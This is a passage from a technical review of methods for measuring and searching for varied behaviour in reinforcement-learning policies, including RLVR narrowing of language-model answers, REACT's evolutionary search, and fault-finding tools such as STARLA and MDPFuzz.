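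A useful descriptor should also give similar values when the same policy runs again. To test this, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis sampled up to 100 policies from each of four methods and ran every policy 32 times. They rescaled each method's descriptors to lie between 0 and 1 and measured their variance between runs. AutoQD's descriptors often had variance orders of magnitude lower than the hand-made descriptors and two other learned ones. Using two runs per policy instead of five made little difference to the search.

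Low variance is good evidence only if the descriptor still separates different policies. Rescaling rules out a descriptor that gives everything the same value, but a few extreme policies could widen the range so much that the rest end up with similar rescaled values. Comparing the variance within each policy with the variance between policies would be a better test.

Averaging over runs also hides variety among runs that begin from the same starting state. A robot that hops on its left leg in half its runs and on its right in the other half has an average foot-contact descriptor of (0.25, 0.25), which describes neither kind of run. Measuring this variety requires a separate descriptor for each run.

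### Repeating the same start

In a deterministic environment, the expected sum of step entropies measures the variety of a sampling policy's runs from one start, but it counts every difference in the action sequence equally. A policy that divides its probability between equally short routes across the grid has a high entropy, although a person might say it always does the same thing. The alternative is to sort runs into meaningful categories and calculate the entropy of the category frequencies.

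Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* for a robot policy from Xiaomi in simulated kitchens. The original policy produces movements by gradually refining random noise, so its distribution over actions can have several peaks. The researchers built a faster version that draws movements from a Gaussian, which has only one peak. Over 50 tasks, the original succeeded in 58.2% of runs and the Gaussian version in 57.6%.

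To compare their variety, Saied and colleagues ran each policy 32 times in each of six scenes, always from the same saved images, robot state and instruction. They recorded which object moved first, counting an object as moved once it had been displaced by more than 5 cm for three consecutive steps. The entropies are in bits:

| Scene | Original policy | Entropy | Gaussian version | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
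| Dishwasher 1 | cup 19, bowl 13 | 0.97 | cup 15, bowl 17 | 1.00 |
| Dishwasher 2 | dish A 32 | 0 | dish A 32 | 0 |
| Lunches 1 | vegetable A 2, vegetable B 30 | 0.34 | vegetable A 1, vegetable B 31 | 0.20 |
| Lunches 2 | chicken A 2, garlic A 30 | 0.34 | garlic A 32 | 0 |
| Leftovers 1 | chicken 4, vegetable 28 | 0.54 | vegetable 32 | 0 |
| Leftovers 2 | vegetable 32 | 0 | vegetable 32 | 0 |

For the first choice, the average was 0.365 bits for the original and 0.200 for the Gaussian version, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. For the full order in which objects moved, the averages were 0.925 and 0.824, but that difference could be due to chance. The two versions had nearly equal success rates, which therefore did not reveal that the Gaussian version varied less in its first choice.

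Saied and colleagues chose these six scenes during an exploratory search, so the numbers apply only to them. Most of the variety comes from failed runs, since the original succeeded in 12 of its 192 attempts and the Gaussian version in 13. A set of 32 runs can also miss rare behaviour. An alternative with a probability of 5% would be absent from about one in five such sets.

The Gaussian version still packed lunches successfully in two different orders from the same start. A policy whose action distribution has a single peak at every decision can still produce clearly different runs, because a small random deviation early on can lead to states where the policy acts differently. Saied and colleagues demonstrated this with a constructed policy, some of whose runs pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other. The kitchen policy also samples binary commands, so the Gaussian movements may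 not have caused the different orders.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a language model's answers?

Much more evidence about repeated runs from one start comes from language models. The start is a question, each run is an answer, and researchers often sample dozens or hundreds of answers to the same question. Much of this work is on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

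The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. As *Let it Calm* (2025) explains, it depends on the probability p that a single answer to a given question is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, averaged over the questions

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of two problems, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.50, while its pass@64 falls from almost 1 to 0.50. A fall in pass@k at large k can therefore reveal narrowing even when pass@1 improves. But pass@k measures variety only indirectly. A model scores 0 if it gives 64 different wrong answers, and 1 if it always gives the same correct answer.

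One reason to expect narrowing is that training maximises average reward. *UpSkill* (2026) considers a question to which the answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. If the model says "yes" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that this objective can put most of the probability on single outputs. But when a mathematics problem has several valid solutions that all earn a reward of 1, the objective allows narrowing without requiring it, because the average reward is the same however the model divides its probability among them.

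Much of the later debate responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which found that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training continued. It also found that the original (base) models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for the open model Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is equivalent to one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence by itself.

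According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur on problems that the base model solves unreliably. Repeated attempts can produce a solution that the base model finds only occasionally, but training can remove that solution. Performance can't fall much on problems that the base model could never solve.

Direct measurements of diversity also show narrowing. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the diversity of solutions sampled from a Qwen-2.5 model before and after training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. All three diversity scores fell on all six sets of mathematics problems. One score fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems.

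Other training stages often remove more variety than reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several versions of a model through their training. Most of the loss came from learning to imitate example answers in one version, and from learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers in another. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept a median of 94% of the original diversity. But in one of the other versions, the reinforcement-learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

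A model's earlier training affects how to interpret results that show no narrowing. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) trained a model on open-ended writing and measured the overlap between five responses to the same prompt. The overlap score was 23.7 before training and 24.0 after. The starting model had been trained to follow instructions, so it may already have lost much of its variety.

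Other studies found that reinforcement learning adds abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains, so overall pass@256 can fall even when the model has gained new abilities. Some of these problems may have been solvable before training, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. However, restricting updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is better evidence of a real gain.

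The largest reported gain comes from *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information. The best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the base model. This is hard to explain by greater reliability alone, but the comparison stops at 16 attempts. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, the trained model was also ahead at 16 attempts but behind at 64.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the models. Sampling answers at a higher softmax temperature can restore some of the variety that training removed. The instructions and the permitted answer length also affect the results. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compared a model before and after 100 steps of training on mathematics. Training appeared to greatly increase the range of problems the model could solve when the base model had to answer without an extended chain of reasoning. But when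 both models could reason at length, within the same limit of about 16,000 tokens, their success rates over many attempts were close. The trained model was still 7.2 points better on a single attempt, and its answers were 25% shorter.

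## Searching for varied behaviour without using reward

REACT uses measures of certainty and diversity to choose which runs of a trained policy a person should watch. Altmann and colleagues argue that a demonstration under the training conditions mostly shows the policy at its best, and that people understand a behaviour better when they can compare it with others. They therefore want to show complete runs that differ from one another, but only a few, because watching runs is tiring.

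Earlier methods such as HIGHLIGHTS show short clips of important moments rather than complete runs. A clip of an agent next to a hole doesn't show how it got there or whether it later reached the target. A complete run shows both, but the viewer also has to watch the uneventful steps.

REACT does not use reward to choose runs. Altmann and colleagues want variety rather than good performance, and leaving out the return lets them use it afterwards to check how varied the chosen runs are. Novelty search, an older method, also ignores the objective and looks only for behaviour unlike what it has already found. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, considered it promising for testing policies because a test that only passes or fails does not show how close a successful run came to failure.

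### From bits to runs

REACT needs a simulator that can start a run from any chosen state, and a policy that gives action probabilities. REACT stores each starting state as a string of bits. In the flat grid, six bits encode the row and six the column. Six bits can represent 64 numbers, but there are only nine rows, so REACT multiplies the number by 9/64 and rounds down. For example, 101101 is binary for 45, and 45 × 9/64 = 6.3, so the agent starts in row 6, counting from 0.

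The 64 codes do not divide evenly among the 9 rows, so one row has eight codes and the others have seven. A random draw is therefore 1.14 times as likely to pick that row as any other. With only four bits, some rows would be twice as likely as others.

The search begins with ten random starts and runs for 40 generations of selection, crossover and mutation, keeping the ten best starts each time. It picks each parent by tournament, drawing a few starts at random and taking the one with the highest score. Crossover, with a probability of 0.75, cuts the codes of two parents at the same point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutation, with a probability of 0.5, flips one bit in a copy of an existing start, so the original stays in the population. The search scores each run in turn against the runs already in the set.

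With these probabilities, a population of ten produces about eight new starts by crossover and five by mutation in each generation, so a whole search of 40 generations takes about 10 + 40 × 13 = 530 runs.

The effect of a mutation depends on which bit it flips. Flipping the first bit of 101101 gives 001101, or 13, and moves the start from row 6 to row 1. Flipping the last bit gives 44, which keeps the start in row 6. Over all possible codes, about 35% of flips leave the starting cell unchanged. A greedy agent then repeats the same run, which scores zero as long as the original is in the set. The search therefore wastes some of its runs.

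Altmann and colleagues chose a population of ten after preliminary experiments. In four test searches, new starts stopped entering the top places sooner when the population was larger, which counts against evolving a larger population and showing only the best ten. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a new run must differ from more competitors in a larger set, and that the first runs have an advantage because the search compares them with fewer others. The published pseudocode has no step for rescoring the runs that survive, so a run that looked unusual beside the first two or three could keep a high score after the search has found many similar ones.

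### A score for being different

The score combines global diversity, local diversity and certainty in what Altmann and colleagues call the joint fitness:

F(τ, 𝒯) = D_global(τ, 𝒯) + min √[(D_local(τ) − D_local(t))² + (C(τ) − C(t))²]

where the minimum is over the runs t in the set 𝒯. The global diversity term measures how far the run's path lies from the nearest other path. For the other term, imagine a chart with local diversity on one axis and certainty on the other, so that every run is a point. The term is the distance from the new run's point to the nearest existing point. The nearest path and the nearest point can belong to different runs.

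Therefore, a run's certainty matters only in how far it is from the other runs' certainty. If every run in the set has a certainty of 0.5 and a local diversity of 0.2, a new run with the same local diversity has a chart distance of 0.45 whether its certainty is 0.95 or 0.05.

However, Altmann and colleagues write that they are "interested in trajectories with low certainties" and that combining the two numbers in this way encourages uncertain runs. That depends on the runs already in the set. If they all have a certainty of 0.95, a more certain run can gain at most 0.05, while a run at 0.5 gains 0.45, so the search will initially favour uncertain runs. But once the search has kept one run at 0.5, another with the same certainty and local diversity gains nothing from this term.

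The search can also favour confident runs, because the certainty of a greedy agent with four actions cannot fall below 0.25. If the runs in the set are all at 0.5, an uncertain run can gain at most 0.25, while a fully certain one gains 0.5. A search meant to find low certainty could subtract C(τ) from the score. The 2024 analysis of the fitness plotted the differences in certainty between runs rather than the certainty of each run, so it doesn't show which kind of run the search favoured in practice.

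The two terms have equal weight. The largest possible distance in the flat grid is 11.3 cells, so a difference of 0.1 in certainty counts as much as a separation of 1.1 cells between paths, if the runs have the same local diversity.

Leaving out the reward also has a cost, because a failed run can look almost the same as a successful one. Suppose the target is at the right-hand end of the middle row, and the set contains one run that crosses the whole row to reach it. The policy gives every action it takes a probability of 0.9. Now compare two new runs:

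- From the left end of the row above, the agent crosses that row and then pushes against the wall, one cell from the target, until time runs out.
- From the left end of the bottom row, the agent crosses that row and then goes up to the target.

| Run | Return | Joint fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the set | 42 | – |
| Stalls next to the target | −100 | 0.09 |
| Succeeds from the bottom row | 38 | 0.32 |

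The search would choose the second success over the failure because, once REACT deletes the repeated steps against the wall, the failed run differs from the original only in being one row higher.

### Results in two gridworlds

Altmann and colleagues first tested REACT on a policy trained for 35,000 steps in the flat grid. They repeated the search on this policy with ten random seeds. They compared the results with the single run from the training start and with the set of ten random starts that REACT begins with, which they call random search.

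They judged each set by how widely and evenly its returns and run lengths were spread, which they showed in box plots. Most random starts gave high returns, partly because many were closer to the target than the training start. REACT's returns were spread more evenly over a larger range and included failures, although most of its runs still reached the target. Its paths also covered more of the grid.

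In HoleyGrid, the gridworld with holes, the policy was trained for 150,000 steps. REACT covered only a slightly larger part of the range of returns and lengths than random starts did. But its runs visited almost the whole grid, while runs from random starts mostly took direct routes to the target.

Return and length are not fully independent checks on the search. Altmann and colleagues say that neither influences the fitness, but length is closely related to local diversity, which is part of the fitness. In the flat grid, a successful run of n steps that never revisits a cell covers n + 1 of the 81 cells and has a return of 50 − n. A search that spreads out local diversity will therefore tend to spread out length and return too. The wider spread among successful runs is mostly a sign that the search optimised its fitness. The failures are better evidence that it found something new, because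 a return of −100 does not follow from the number of cells visited.

The joint fitness rose throughout the search but improved little in the last ten generations. Altmann and colleagues take this levelling off as a sign of convergence, but by then the search had made about 400 runs in a grid with only 80 starts, so it may have had few new starts left to try.

They also found that the runs with the lowest global diversity in the final set had the largest chart distances, and they think this justifies using both terms. Selection alone could produce that pattern, because when a search keeps the runs with the highest sum of any two scores, a run that is low on one is kept only if it is high on the other.

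In HoleyGrid, the middle half of REACT's returns was above zero, and Altmann and colleagues conclude from this that the policy could be called robust. This inference is unsafe. REACT selects runs for being different, so the proportion of failures in its set is not an estimate of how often the policy fails. A policy that fails from only four of 80 starts, each time in an unusual place, could have all four failures among the ten chosen runs, while a policy that fails in nearly the same way from 30 starts could have only one.

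### A robot arm at three stages of training

The last experiment used FetchReach, a simulated robot arm that has to move its gripper to a target point. Every run lasts 50 steps, and the agent loses a point for each step in which the gripper is more than 0.05 units from the target. During training, the gripper starts in the centre of the workspace and the target appears at a random point up to 0.3 units away.

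Altmann and colleagues compared three policies, which they had trained with soft actor-critic for different numbers of steps. Under the training conditions they performed as follows:

| Training steps | Return | Distance moved by the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −1.8 | 0.73 |
| 3 million | −1.7 | 0.12 |
| 5 million | −1.6 | 0.11 |

All three policies brought the gripper close to the target within about two steps. The least-trained policy then looks clearly worse, because its gripper moved more than twice as far as the most distant target required.

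For the search, the initial state included the target's position as well as the gripper's. Each position has three coordinates, each encoded in nine bits, which gives 54 bits in total and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible initial states. Altmann and colleagues increased the population to 30 and the number of generations to 1,000.

With REACT's starts, the median return fell and the spread of returns grew with longer training, even though the return under the training conditions had improved. Returns from the 30 random starts did not differ informatively between the policies. REACT's distance results matched those from training, with longer training making the movements shorter and more consistent. REACT also found one very unusual run by the policy trained for 3 million steps.

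Altmann and colleagues suggest that the longer-trained policies had overfitted to the training starts. The policy with the least training reached the targets fastest but moved less precisely than the others. A developer who needs speed from unusual starts might therefore choose the least-trained policy, which they would have rejected on its training results. This is the 2024 paper's best result for REACT, because neither the training runs nor the random starts pointed to that choice.

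There was only one policy for each length of training, and two policies trained for the same time can differ by chance. The search also chose separate starts for each policy, so the median return may have fallen because the longer-trained policies were worse or because the search happened to find harder starts for them. Running every policy from all 90 selected starts would remove the difference in starts and take only 270 runs.

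Certainty may also have outweighed diversity in the fitness by different amounts for each policy, because certainty scores for continuous actions are unbounded.

### Ten random runs against more than 500

The random baseline in the gridworlds used ten runs, while the search used about 530. In FetchReach, a population of 30 with the same crossover and mutation probabilities produces about 38 new starts per generation, or about 38,000 over the whole search, compared with 30 runs for the baseline.

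REACT therefore had three advantages over random starts: it could make many more runs, choose among them with the joint fitness, and use good starts to generate new ones. Only the last is evolutionary search, and the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

The number of runs alone could explain why REACT found more failures in the flat grid. If the policy fails from four of the 80 starts, ten random draws have about a 60% chance of missing all four. With 530 random draws, that chance is practically zero. Altmann and colleagues report that random search did not always find the starts from which the agent comes to a standstill, but a sample of ten would often miss rare failures even if random search is a good method.

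A developer could also run the policy from all 80 starts. If the agent acts greedily, this shows everything it does in the flat grid, using less than a sixth of the search's 530 runs. If the agent samples its actions, 530 runs would be enough for six from each start.

The developer would still need to choose ten runs to show. There are about 1.6 trillion possible sets of ten, too many to compare, but it would probably work well to start with any run and repeatedly add the one with the highest joint fitness relative to those already chosen. This requires at most 3,160 comparisons between pairs of runs and no further use of the simulator.

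A fairer test of the evolutionary part would give random search the same number of runs and keep the best ten by the same fitness measure. If REACT still produced a more varied set, the extra variety would come from crossover and mutation. The crossover and mutation settings also seem to matter. When Altmann and colleagues combined a low crossover probability with a high mutation probability, the spread of run lengths was not significantly better than with ten random starts, although the returns were still more varied.

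In the abstract of the conference version, Altmann and colleagues report increases of up to 400% in fidelity, a score for how widely a set's returns are spread. These increases support evolutionary search only if the methods compared chose from similar numbers of runs.

### Does random sampling break down in larger spaces?

Altmann and colleagues expect random sampling to scale poorly when more of the environment can vary, such as the target position or the layout. They say evolutionary methods are known to cover growing search spaces efficiently. On the flat grid, varying the target's position as well as the agent's gives 81 × 80 = 6,480 combinations, few enough to run them all. But if each of the other 79 cells could also contain a hole, there would be about 6 × 10²³ layouts for every combination.

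Exhaustive testing is then impossible, but that alone does not make evolution better than random sampling. Evolution helps when changing or combining good starts tends to produce more good starts. The joint fitness partly works against this, because a new start close to a good one often leads to a similar run, which scores poorly. Evolution could still have an advantage if unusual behaviour is concentrated in one part of the space and varies widely there.

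No study seems to have compared REACT with random sampling in a large space using equal numbers of runs. FetchReach has a large space, but the numbers of runs were very unequal. The closest evidence comes from searches for crashes. These searches use the reward, so they can show whether guided search in general has an advantage in large spaces, but not whether REACT's fitness function gives one.

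Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five guided methods 12 hours each on three tasks. In Mountain Car, only the car's starting position varied. The start had 15 varying numbers in BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and 63 in the driving simulator CARLA. To exclude impossible starts, they counted a crash only if another, more robust policy succeeded from the same start. They also sorted the crashes into groups with similar trajectories. The table compares random testing with one of the guided methods, a quality-diversity search, and gives averages over five repetitions:

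| Task | Crashes: random | Crashes: guided | Crashes per 100 runs: random | Crashes per 100 runs: guided | Groups: random | Groups: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5,731 | 5,455 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 8,026 | 7,330 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| CARLA | 157 | 195 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that random testing becomes less effective in large spaces. The crash totals fit this, since the guided search found more crashes than random testing only in CARLA. But its results there varied so much between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about two-thirds of the average, that the difference could be due to chance.

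The guided search found more crashes per run than random testing in all three tasks, about 1.3 times as many in Mountain Car, 3.1 times in BipedalWalker and 1.4 times in CARLA. Random testing found more crashes in total in the two smaller tasks because it completed more runs in 12 hours, more than three times as many in BipedalWalker. The guided search's advantage per run did not grow steadily with the size of the space, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, so the effect of size cannot be isolated from these figures.

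For REACT, the number of groups is more relevant than the number of crashes. Random testing found the same or nearly the same number of groups as the guided search in the two smaller tasks, and more in CARLA, the largest space. This is the opposite of what Altmann and colleagues expect, although a search that optimised variety directly might do better.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, limited the number of tests instead of the time, giving random testing and two guided searches 5,000 tests each on seven tasks. The guided searches make small changes to earlier starting states and keep the changed versions that lower the reward. The guided searches found more failures than random testing in six tasks. In two of these, CARLA and a navigation task with several cooperating agents, the failures from random testing seemed more widely spread, while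 those from the guided searches seemed concentrated in particular clusters. This evidence is visual and comes from flattening the starting states into two dimensions, which can distort distances.

The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods found about the same number of failures. The initial force on the spacecraft varied in two dimensions. Mazouni and Gotlieb then ran the policy from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that about 0.5% failed, with the failures concentrated in certain regions. They had expected guided search to do better in such a space, because it could have moved towards those regions. A two-dimensional start space can therefore be small enough to map in detail even when it is continuous. For another task, in which a taxi collects passengers on a grid, they enlarged the map so that nobody could list every state.

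### Whether the chosen runs help people

REACT is meant to help people understand a policy, but Altmann and colleagues did not test this with users. They think how useful the runs are depends on the task, and they wanted a method that applies to any task. Seeing runs with a wide spread of returns could help a viewer notice the policy's weaknesses, but it could also mislead the viewer about how common those weaknesses are.

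*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes an online experiment in which participants watched videos of a policy in its training environment and then answered questions about how well it would perform in a test environment with different starting states. The experiment compared videos of runs from the usual starting region, critical states, and ten runs from starting states chosen to cover the reachable states evenly. The researchers expected the ten varied runs to help most, because only they show what happens outside the usual region.

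A similar experiment could compare ten REACT runs with ten runs from evenly spread starting states. If participants predicted the policy's performance equally well from both, the search would require extra computation without improving their understanding.

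## Searching for failures, and for different kinds of failure

REACT finds a failure only if the failed run looks unusual next to the others. A tester who wants to know whether a policy is safe to use can instead search for failures directly. Zolfagharian and colleagues did this in 2022 with STARLA, which treats low certainty as one of three signs that a run is close to a fault. Other researchers object that a search rewarded only for finding faults may return the same crash many times, so they reward it for finding different kinds of fault.

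### Splicing recorded runs

Most fault searches change the initial state and run the policy. STARLA instead evolves whole episodes, each a recorded list of states and actions, and creates most new ones without running the simulator. A fault here means a broken safety requirement, whatever the return. In Cart-Pole, moving the cart more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track is a fault, but the pole falling over is not. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, crossing the left-hand edge is a fault.

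The search begins with 1,500 episodes from random initial states. Its objective is to lower three scores for each episode: the return, the predicted probability that the episode contains no fault, and the average margin.

STARLA predicts faults with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. To simplify the forest's input, STARLA groups states by the values that the agent's network assigns to the actions. It divides each value by a fixed bucket width and rounds up. With a width of 1, states with action values (12.3, 11.6) and (12.8, 11.1) both become (13, 12), so they belong to the same abstract state. The forest's input then only has to record which abstract states an episode passed through.

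On held-out episodes, the forest's precision and recall were both 97% in Cart-Pole and about 99% in Mountain Car. These figures are less impressive than they look because a complete episode includes its ending, and so the forest may only be detecting the states in which faults occur.

Crossover picks a parent episode and a random step in it, then looks for another episode that passes through the same abstract state. It swaps the parts of the two episodes that follow that state. Suppose the cart stays near the centre in one episode but drifts off the track in another. If both pass through the same abstract state, the search can join the beginning of the first episode to the end of the second, creating a new episode that ends in a fault.

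Mutation changes one state slightly, for example by tilting the pole a little further. In this case the search does run the simulator, to find out what the policy does next.

STARLA chooses survivors with MOSA, an algorithm from software testing that favours the best episode on each of the three scores over good compromises between them. An archive stores every episode that passes a set threshold on at least one score. The search stops after at most ten generations.

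### Checking that the policy would do it

A spliced episode may be impossible, because two states with similar action values can have the cart in different places, and no cart could jump from one to the other. The policy may also prefer different actions in the two states, since action values of (12.9, 12.1) and (12.1, 12.9) both round up to (13, 13).

Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore run the archived episodes in the simulator after the search. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, they show it the recorded state in place of the simulator's current state. If the agent then takes the recorded action, the run continues; otherwise, they discard the episode.

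They defend this substitution by arguing that real sensors are imprecise and that the swapped states are very similar. In 94% of the deviations in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car, the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the standard version of Mountain Car, the position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, while the velocity never exceeds 0.07 in either direction. A car near the bottom of the valley at −0.4 and one near the left-hand edge at −1.1 can therefore have a cosine distance of only 0.003. Some of the confirmed faults may occur only if the agent sees the wrong state at a critical moment.

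### What uncertain episodes contribute

STARLA searches for near-ties because they make the agent's action easy to flip. The average margin suits this search because every step of an episode is equally likely to be the mutation point, so the average equals the expected margin at that point. An episode with a single near-tie in 100 steps has a high average margin and is a poor candidate, since a mutation has only a 1% chance of hitting the near-tie.

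However, mutations made up only a small part of the search: an average of 128 of the 5,441 episodes run in the simulator for Cart-Pole, and 139 of 2,948 for Mountain Car. Crossover can pass on the effects of a mutation, but it only recombines recorded actions and does not flip any.

Seeking near-ties may also produce more episodes that the policy would not follow. If the two action values of an abstract state fall into different buckets, every state in the group has the same preferred action. If they fall into the same bucket, as in (13, 13), the preferred action can differ between states in the group, so a splice there is more likely to fail the check.

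Zolfagharian and colleagues found that STARLA worked better with a threshold of 0.04 for the average margin, but they report neither a search without this score nor the number of faults it added to the archive.

### Faults found by STARLA and by random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on equal numbers of simulated episodes. They counted the budget in two ways, because a tester may already have the 1,500 starting episodes from whoever trained the agent. The results for STARLA are averages over 20 searches:

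| Task | Starting episodes | Budget (episodes) | Faults: STARLA | Faults: random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but faults were easy to find in these policies. A third of the random runs in Cart-Pole and 13% of those in Mountain Car contained one. A search is most useful when faults are rare, and these results don't show how STARLA would perform in that case. In Mountain Car, only 16% of the episodes STARLA ran were confirmed faults when its starting episodes weren't counted against the testing budget, which is low for a method that selects promising episodes.

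Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing could do better on tasks with fast simulators if testing were limited by time instead. A STARLA search in Cart-Pole took 89 minutes on average.

The table counts faulty episodes, not kinds of fault. Crossover copies the endings of episodes, so many of the 2,367 faulty episodes in Cart-Pole could begin differently but end in the same crash.

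### Rewarding runs that look new

Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for informative and diverse faults rather than as many as possible. A hundred crashes at the same bend may all come from one defect. A varied set gives developers a better idea of the range of wrong decisions the policy can make and how much of its behaviour the tests have covered.

An earlier method, *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), already favoured new behaviour. It adapts fuzzing, a standard way to test software by feeding it randomly altered inputs. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of initial states and repeatedly picks one, changes it slightly and runs the policy from the changed state. If the run ends in a crash, MDPFuzz records the changed state. Otherwise, it adds the changed state to the pool if the run has a lower return than the one before the change, or if its sequence of states is "fresh", meaning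 unlike those already seen.

Comparing each new run with all the old ones would be slow. With 1,000 stored runs of a driving policy, it took Pang and colleagues 54 seconds per comparison. MDPFuzz therefore summarises the old runs with two Gaussian mixture models, which approximate a distribution by adding up several bell curves. One model estimates the density g(s) of single states, which is high where the old runs often went. The other estimates the density g(s,s′) of pairs of consecutive states. The density of a whole run is

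g(τ) = g(s₀) × [g(s₀,s₁)/g(s₀)] × [g(s₁,s₂)/g(s₁)] × …

Each ratio estimates how common it was to go from one state to the next. A run counts as fresh if g(τ) is below 0.01. The search then updates both models, so similar runs will no longer seem fresh. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds no matter how many runs came before.

This score is a product over the steps of a run, so it can shrink towards zero in long runs, as the product of action probabilities does. Because it uses densities, it can also grow without limit. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a product of about 13,800 after 100 steps. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most values were either close to zero or practically infinite. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference to the number of faults found.

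MDPFuzz also looks for starts where a small change matters. It shifts each start slightly, runs the policy again and divides the change in return by the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.1 lowers the return from 34 to −100, the sensitivity is 1,340, while a fall to 33 gives only 10. The search picks starts in proportion to their sensitivity. Unlike STARLA's margin, sensitivity needs an extra run, but it measures the effect on the outcome rather than how easily an action might flip. It also works for policies without action probabilities.

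### Did freshness help?

Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz to test five models for 12 hours each, including two driving policies, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a group of agents that had to reach landmarks without colliding. It found an average of 81 to 162 crashes per model. They reported that it found far fewer without the freshness rule. In the aircraft task, the version without freshness found hardly any new crashes after four hours and soon ran out of starts, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours.

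Mazouni and Gotlieb could not confirm this advantage, and they found serious errors in the published code. In the landmark task, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed during the run and the pool filled with final states. In Bipedal Walker, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing. The code included the version without freshness for only one task, and that version still calculated the density without using it. This would have wasted time in a comparison with a time limit, and Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison was run this way.

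After they corrected the errors and added the missing versions, the search without freshness found more faults in three of the four tasks they reran, all but driving. To compare the search with random testing on seven tasks, they rewrote both versions from scratch and limited the number of tests, so speed no longer mattered. The version without freshness found at least as many faults as the full version in all seven tasks, including 175% more in the aircraft task and 33% more in driving. Calculating freshness more than doubled the total running time in every task except driving. None of the 20 combinations of settings they tried for the mixture models was consistently best.

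This is strong evidence that freshness does not help MDPFuzz find more faults. It is weaker evidence about variety, because Mazouni and Gotlieb mainly counted faults, and a search that finds fewer faults could still find more kinds of them.

The number of crashes can also matter when the aim is to repair a policy. Pang and colleagues labelled crash runs in the aircraft task with the correct actions and trained the model further on these and on ordinary runs. Another 12-hour search then found 29 crashes instead of 139, while the average return on 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same. But MDPFuzz produced both the training examples and the final test, so the repaired model could still have other kinds of failure that this method rarely finds.

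Later methods guide the search differently. CureFuzz (He et al., 2024) replaces the density with a curiosity score and selects starting states by balancing novelty against fault discovery. Ul Haq et al. (2023) train a second agent to disturb the simulation during a run, treating each of several safety requirements as a separate objective.

### Keeping the worst run of each kind

Mazouni and colleagues made variety a more explicit goal by applying quality diversity to a fixed policy. Researchers normally use quality diversity to find many good policies that behave differently, but here the search varies only the initial state. Mazouni and colleagues tested deterministic policies and fixed the simulator's randomness, so each initial state gives exactly one run and one behaviour descriptor.

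The search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible descriptors into a grid, here of 50 by 50 boxes. In Lunar Lander, for example, the descriptor is the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The algorithm first runs the policy from 1,000 random starts and stores each start in the box that matches its landing. If two starts share a box, it keeps only the one with the lower return. It then repeatedly picks a stored start, changes it slightly, runs the policy from the new start and stores that start by the same rule.

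Suppose the box for fast landings left of the pad holds a start with a return of 20. A new start that leads to the same kind of landing with a return of −80 would replace it. The search would keep a start with a return of 100 if it led to a new kind of landing. The search favours low returns, but a separate pass-or-fail test determines whether each run is a fault.

Their second method, novelty search, scores a run only by its average distance to the three nearest runs in descriptor space, so it is closer to REACT.

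Each method had 5,000 tests on each of three tasks: Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker with varying obstacles, and Taxi with varying positions for the taxi, its passenger and the destination. The table compares the median number of distinct faulty starts with random testing, over ten repetitions:

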